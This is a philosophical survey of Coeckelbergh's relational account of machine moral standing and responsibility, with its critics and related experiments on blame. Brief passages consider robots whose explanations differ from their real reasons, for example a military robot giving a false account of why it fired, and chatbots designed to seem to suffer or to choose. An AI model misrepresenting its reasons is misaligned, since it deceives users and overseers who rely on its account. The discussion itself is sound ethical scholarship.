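Several critics think the relational approach depends on the properties it was supposed to replace. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh discuss three of these critics. Abootaleb Safdari says that Coeckelbergh's version is superficial and risks returning to the properties approach. Henrik Skaug Sætra calls relationalism a "camouflaged variety" of that approach, because how people relate to something depends on its properties. Sven Nyholm agrees that people don't usually identify a being's properties first and then work out how to treat it, but he thinks properties, especially mental ones, still help determine which treatment is appropriate.

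Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they meant to change the role of properties, not to do without them. In their view, people first respond to another being as one that matters, and then "find" in it the properties that justify the response. They add that nobody has access to what a thing is in itself, only to how it appears. They turn Sætra's charge around, arguing that the properties approach is the one in disguise because it presents the results of social relations as their cause.

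Part of Sætra's objection still holds. People cuddle a robot seal because of its soft fur and big eyes, which are real properties of the robot rather than projections. But this does not make relationalism a disguised properties approach, because defenders of that approach think moral standing depends on something like sentience, and fur affects how people treat the seal without giving it moral standing.

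Nyholm's objection is harder to answer. Suppose a patient lies still on an operating table and everyone thinks she is unconscious, but the anaesthetic has failed and another drug is keeping her from moving. When the surgeon finds out, he will be horrified at what he has been doing to her. He will think her pain mattered before he knew about it, and he did not project it onto her to justify how he was treating her. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh may be right about the order in which people usually form their beliefs, but that does not answer Nyholm's question about what makes the treatment right or wrong.

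The appeal to things in themselves does not help. For Kant, everything that science can study belongs to the world of appearances, including nerves and anaesthetics as well as fur. Even if nobody can know things in themselves, that is no more reason to disregard evidence about a patient's pain than evidence about her blood pressure. The appeal is also awkward for Coeckelbergh. He rejected the contrast between a thing in itself and its appearance in 2013, as part of his attempt to get away from Descartes, but he and Gunkel relied on it in 2025.

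### The charge of relativism

If standing depends on relations, it seems that a beagle in a family home could have it while a beagle in a laboratory does not. Vincent Müller, Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio have raised such worries. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that relativism need not mean that anything goes. They quote Robert Scott, who takes it to mean that people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them. They also endorse what Charles Ess calls ethical pluralism, in which cultures share norms but interpret and apply them differently.

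Coeckelbergh adds that once a community has established a moral status, it becomes a social fact that no individual can change at will. The community's language also limits what anyone can sensibly say about that status. For example, someone who claimed today that some human beings have no moral standing would persuade few people.

This is a good answer to the worry that each person could make up their own morality, but it does not address the worry about whole societies. In a society of slaveholders, it was also a social fact that some people were property, and the abolitionist's words seemed to make no sense. The more stable such facts are, the worse the problem becomes. Coeckelbergh was readier to admit this in 2023, when he accepted a form of cultural relativism, than in the 2025 chapter, which says that the relational turn does not endorse relativism as usually defined. Ess's kind of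 pluralism would help, but it assumes shared norms, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do not explain why every culture should share the right ones.

They could make a better reply using their own relational view. Slavery was a relation, and the slaveholders' account of it left out how it appeared to the people they enslaved. An account that included both sides would have shown that the slaveholders were wrong, whatever their society agreed on. The same reasoning applies to the beagle in the laboratory, if things appear some way to the beagle. Whether it applies to a robot depends on whether anything appears to the robot, which is a question about consciousness.

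### Living beings before AI

Coeckelbergh came close to this question in his review of *The Machine Question*. If machines are to have a face, he asked, what kind of vulnerability do they have, and what violence can anyone do to them? He thought that a machine's face could appear only to people who saw that vulnerability. His point was about what people come to see, which leaves open whether the vulnerability is real. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which surveys this debate, Moosavi argues that machine learning does not bring AI any closer to having "a good of one's own". If that is right, nothing can go well or badly for a machine as it can for a dog.

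In the comment *Against AI Welfare* (2025), Dorsch, Coeckelbergh and seven colleagues criticize the movement to protect the welfare of AI systems. They propose a "Precarity Guideline", centred on a kind of vulnerability, for deciding who or what is entitled to care. In the ordinary sense, something is precarious if its continued existence is insecure. They add that humanitarian crises, the loss of species and climate change are further reasons to put living beings first.

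The conclusion fits Coeckelbergh's earlier views. In *The Moral Standing of Machines* he doubted that robots would ever appear as true others and called the treatment of animals a more urgent concern. Avoiding any test for hidden suffering also fits his work since 2009.

The reasoning fits much less well. Dorsch and colleagues ground the guideline in "empirically identifiable features", which the preprint, *Why Care Practices Should Prioritize Living Beings Over AI*, called "objectively observable". In the chapter with Gunkel, also from 2025, social *relationships* are objectively observable and decide moral status. The guideline starts from a feature, checks which beings have it and concludes that they are entitled to care. Coeckelbergh had criticized these three steps since 2012. The feature is easier to observe than consciousness, so the guideline avoids one of his two doubts, but the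 other, about why this feature should be the one that counts, still applies.

Coeckelbergh could say that entitlement to care is narrower than moral standing, or that the features count only as they appear within human practices of care. But if relations decided the matter, the woman who has looked after her robot seal for a year would have some claim on its behalf that she could not make for a stray dog she had never met. The guideline favours the dog, and most people would agree because the dog can go hungry.

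## Objections, experiments and Coeckelbergh's later view of responsibility

Coeckelbergh's claim about virtual moral agency seems to have drawn less comment than his later view of moral standing. According to *The History of AI Rights Research*, researchers who write about AI rights have often seemed unaware of colleagues with overlapping interests. Something similar happened with agency, and some of the best objections to Coeckelbergh's 2009 argument come from people who were responding to someone else. Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* (2021), attacks a position very close to Coeckelbergh's and cites Himma, but never mentions Coeckelbergh. Véliz, in *Moral zombies* (2021), quotes him as someone who thinks machines can be moral agents, but from a 2016 paper on self-driving cars. Schmitz and Bryson, in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI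 in Bureaucracies* (2025), discuss his approach directly, but cite work from 2010 and 2012.

### Whether the appearance deceives

In 2006 Robert and Linda Sparrow objected to robot carers for elderly people because such robots deceive. They argued that people who feel loved by a robot are mistaken, and that failing to see the world accurately is itself a minor moral failure. Coeckelbergh had touched on this worry in 2010, and he replied to it at length in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012). He divided the charge into three claims:

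1. Emotional robots intend to deceive.
2. Their emotions are not real.
3. They pretend to be a kind of thing that they are not.

He rejects the first claim because intentions require consciousness, which he says the robots we know don't have. This reply is odd, because three years earlier he had recommended agnosticism about machine consciousness. Designers do have intentions, but he thinks most of them only want people to accept their robots. He adds that nobody objects to showing young children films in which rabbits talk. Children grow out of believing in talking rabbits, but a man with dementia may never find out what his robot is, so the comparison works less well for him.

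On the second claim, Coeckelbergh asks what "real" emotions would be. They might be emotions that start in a living body, but he doubts that this matters to someone who enjoys a robot's company. Or they might express an inner self, but he points out that this ideal is modern and Romantic, and that Buddhists, among others, do without such a self. He leaves out the most obvious meaning, that somebody feels them. A widow whose robot tells her that it missed her wants to know whether it did, much more than whether the feeling started in a living body or expresses an inner self.

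Against the third claim he appeals to phenomenology, which studies things as people experience them. A robot appears as a machine in the laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to give either appearance priority. He also finds it paternalistic for philosophers to tell contented users that their experience is an illusion. But the two appearances are not equally reliable for predicting what the robot will do. Suppose the widow's robot has no way of detecting falls. If she falls, she may expect her companion to worry and fetch help, but an engineer would correctly expect it to do nothing.

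Coeckelbergh's advice to designers is more cautious than his argument. He suggests that people may one day ask only whether a robot's emotional responses suit the situation, though he does not know whether that change would be good. For now, he advises designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid provoking accusations of deception.

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, tried to discuss the problem without relying on the word "deception". He started from Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who compared interface design with stage magic in 1993. Tognazzini thought a magician may pretend to have supernatural powers during the show, as long as he doesn't claim them outside the theatre. Coeckelbergh found this attractive but thought it separated reality from illusion too sharply. He proposed treating the designer, the user and the machine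 as performing together, and asking whether the performance and its consequences are good. On this view, a care home might accept a robot that plays cards with the residents but not one that takes the role of a daughter.

Coeckelbergh concludes that if users help to create the performance, they share responsibility for it with the designers. This is plausible for someone who buys a talking robot, names it and enjoys the pretence, but hardly for the man with dementia. Coeckelbergh says that people generally know there is a show, but his critics were worried about people who don't. To work out a user's share of the responsibility, we have to ask whether they knew the robot was a machine. That question relies on the distinction between what the robot seems to be and what it is, which Coeckelbergh wanted to avoid.

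### Holding someone responsible by mistake

Champagne was replying to the philosopher Daniel Tigard, who had described two ways of thinking about responsibility. On the first, people's attitudes and practices determine who is responsible, so holding someone responsible comes before their being responsible. On the second, responsibility is an objective property that good judges detect. Tigard declined to choose between them, but he thought people could adapt some of their practices to AI. Champagne defends the second view.

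Champagne imagines a tourist in China whom the police accuse of spying. They ask her where a secret briefcase is, and she says that she doesn't know, which is also what a spy would say. State television broadcasts the story and a billion people blame her. Champagne argues that this blame can't make her guilty, just as it can't give her knowledge of where the briefcase is. He thinks robots are in the same position, since they lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, however good their answers are.

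The example refutes the view that blame creates responsibility. In 2009 Coeckelbergh claimed that appearances *justify* people in ascribing responsibility, and he could say that what the viewers had seen justified them. But the tourist knows they are wrong. The problem of other minds concerns other people's minds, so she does not have to rely on appearances when she protests her innocence. Her protest means something only if there is a truth that appearances can miss. In the robot's case, we would need to know whether there is anyone in the tourist's position, and the robot's behaviour alone doesn't settle that.

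Champagne's other main example is weaker. A woman worked as a nurse in Quebec for twenty years before officials discovered that she was an impostor and dismissed her. He takes the reaction to show that people care whether someone is *really* a nurse, even when there is no evidence of poor work. But the head of the province's nursing order was worried about what she might have done to patients. A licence is evidence of how a nurse will cope with emergencies that have not happened yet, so even someone who judged entirely by appearances would want to see it.

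Véliz argues more specifically that moral agency requires sentience because a being that has never felt pain can't understand what it means to inflict it.

Champagne also cites a finding from robotics that the components that give the explanations people trust most need not be the ones that make a robot perform its task best. This makes the worry practical, because a military robot could give a moving account of why it fired that had nothing to do with the actual reason. People also misreport their own reasons, but engineers can build a robot with separate components for explaining and acting.

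### Companies that design the appearance

Schmitz and Bryson warn of "ethics sinks" in government offices that use AI, arrangements that let responsibility drain away. Treating a machine as a moral agent can create such a sink, because people may then fail to notice that no human is answering for a decision. Suppose an automated assistant turns down a claim for housing benefit and apologizes warmly. The claimant might spend an hour arguing with it and never learn which official chose the rule it applied.

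Schmitz and Bryson object to Coeckelbergh's view that if people judge machines by how they appear, companies can design the appearance to suit themselves. But their objection shifts from moral agency to moral standing. They introduce his view as one about how society attributes moral agency, then describe it as one about whom society owes a duty of care. Their example, in which a product gains moral status through a big advertising budget, is also about standing. A company can deceive people about standing to gain sympathy, by convincing them that its chatbot can suffer, or about agency to excuse itself, by convincing them that the chatbot made its own choice.

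The objection also applies to agency, and it may be stronger there. In 2009 Coeckelbergh argued from the claim that going by appearance works well enough among human beings. It works partly because people have only limited control over how they appear to those who know them well. A manufacturer, however, can test many voices and choose the one that draws the most blame away from the company. Coeckelbergh's view offers some protection against this, since he held that the people behind a machine must prove that they were not responsible, though this helps only if someone asks them for that proof. But the objection concerns the effects of blaming machines, so it does not settle whether a machine could ever deserve blame.

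Schmitz and Bryson have a separate reason for thinking that it couldn't. They hold that a moral agent must respond reliably to penalties. People have a lasting aversion to losing their jobs or their freedom, whereas an operator can delete a program's aversions or replace its memory. This test avoids the problem of other minds because it doesn't depend on consciousness. An engineer can check whether the operator can switch the aversion off. However, the test is better suited to running an organization than to judging what someone deserves. Most people would think an official a better moral agent if she would go to prison before signing an unlawful order, even though that makes her hard to deter.

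### Experiments on blame and appearance

Champagne predicts that people will go on demanding real responsibility, while Coeckelbergh thinks they already judge by appearance. Psychologists can test such claims. Bertram Malle and colleagues examined the effect of looks in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016). Participants judged a dilemma in which doing nothing lets four people die and acting saves them by killing one person. They blamed a human more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. When the researchers added pictures, this difference between human and robot appeared only for a mechanical-looking robot, not for a humanoid one.

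The result supports Coeckelbergh's view that appearance affects whom people blame. It gives less support to his view that blaming on the basis of appearance is justified, because the robots faced the same choice and only the picture changed. A juror who went easier on a defendant because of his face would likewise be making a mistake. But Coeckelbergh's "appearance" covers much more than looks, including whether a machine seems to choose freely and to know right from wrong.

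Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, used written descriptions to vary the agent. They analysed answers from 513 people in the United States, each of whom read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who spreads a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot "equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered, while in others the season was dry and many people fell ill. Participants rated how wrong Jarvis's action was on a seven-point scale.

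The kind of agent had no significant overall effect on judgements of wrongness (p = .758), although Stuart and Kneer had expected participants to judge the human being most harshly and the robot least harshly. On a scale from 0 to 1, its effect size was .001, compared with .018 for the outcome and .189 for whether Jarvis knew. Knowledge made a similar difference for all three kinds of agent, but the effect of the outcome varied slightly between them.

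This result bears only indirectly on Coeckelbergh's argument. Stuart and Kneer point out that judging an action wrong differs from blaming someone for it, because a person in a moral dilemma may act wrongly whatever they do and still deserve no blame. The story also told participants what Jarvis knew, so they did not have to judge this from how he appeared. It described the robot as able to "take his own decisions", which already settled much of what philosophers disagree about. The agent's state of mind mattered most to participants. This is easier to reconcile with the idea that people use appearance to find out about minds than with Coeckelbergh's stronger claim that only appearance matters to them.

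The more recent evidence that Schmitz and Bryson cite concerns moral status more than blame. They cite a 2025 study by Ladak and colleagues as evidence that people ascribe moral status to AI systems based on interacting with them, and add that human-like features, such as expressions of emotion, are especially influential. They therefore think it plausible that Coeckelbergh's relational view describes how people actually ascribe moral status, and this is part of what worries them.

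None of these experiments can show that people are *right* to blame machines. Stuart and Kneer accept this, but they reply that blame is a social phenomenon and that the "court of public opinion" often decides who deserves it. Public opinion does decide whose reputation suffers, but it also ruins innocent people, as in the case of the tourist in China. The companies in their study are better evidence for Coeckelbergh, since people hold companies responsible although it is unclear that a company has all the mental traits that blame usually requires. But people can also call a company's directors and employees to account.

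Experiments could do more to test Coeckelbergh's premise that going by appearance works well enough. For example, if people who blamed a robot then blamed its manufacturer less, that would be a reason not to extend the practice to machines. Stuart and Kneer's experiment couldn't reveal such an effect because all its questions were about Jarvis.

### Why only humans answer for AI

By 2017 Coeckelbergh himself was warning against holding machines responsible. His paper on deception mentions virtual responsibility once, where he predicts that people will be increasingly tempted to acknowledge it in machines and says that doing so would be a mistake. He argues that a machine can perform agency but not responsibility, because people expect a response and get only a reaction. He concludes that humans "must remain responsible" and leaves the full justification for another occasion.

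The distinction between a response and a reaction needs justification. If the difference is in how machines appear, it may not last, since a chatbot can already give reasons when challenged, and apologize. If the difference depends on something beyond appearance, Coeckelbergh is relying on the kind of hidden fact he had wanted to avoid.

Two years later, Coeckelbergh (2019) simply assumed the conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* starts from two conditions that go back to Aristotle: a responsible agent must have enough control over an action and must know what they are doing. Coeckelbergh grants that advanced AI may *appear* to be a responsible agent, but he assumes that it lacks freedom and consciousness and therefore can't be responsible. He says he makes this assumption "to clear the ground", and he leaves open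 whether it holds for metaphysical reasons or is a social convention. He mentions that he has addressed the topic elsewhere but doesn't explain why he no longer argues as he did in 2009.

In practice the change is small, because in 2009 he also blamed the designers and users of the machines of the time. But his reason then was that those machines did not *appear* free or able to tell right from wrong, and he allowed that a future machine might. In 2019 his reason is that an AI can't "really" act freely or know what it is doing, which is close to the standard account he had rejected.

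The assumption let him turn to the more practical problem that it can be hard to say *which* humans are responsible. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the candidates included the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state regulator. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Coeckelbergh adds a problem of "many things", since a faulty sensor may feed bad data to software that works as intended. Responsibility is also harder to trace when developers wrote part of the code years earlier for another purpose.

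Knowledge is a further difficulty. A judge may rely on a program that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend without knowing how it reached its estimate. Coeckelbergh says that, in a sense, she doesn't know what she is doing, and she can't give the prisoner a proper answer when he asks why he must stay in jail. Coeckelbergh thinks she owes him one, because responsibility is a relation between the person who acts and those whom the action affects. This is his most useful addition to the subject, because it explains why developers should make AI systems explainable to the judge, who needs to understand enough to answer the prisoner. He thinks society should consider whether to automate decisions so heavily when they come too fast for anyone to answer in time, as in some missile defence and financial trading.

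The argument does not by itself show that the answer must come from a human. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* uses Coeckelbergh's relational approach to argue that people's demands for answers from some devices are worth satisfying. Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can really explain and give reasons. The robotics finding that Champagne cites partly supports this. If the program produced its explanation separately from its estimate, the prisoner could hear a clear answer and still not know why he was in jail. But that would be a reason to distrust some machines, and a judge can also give reasons that did not lead to her decision.
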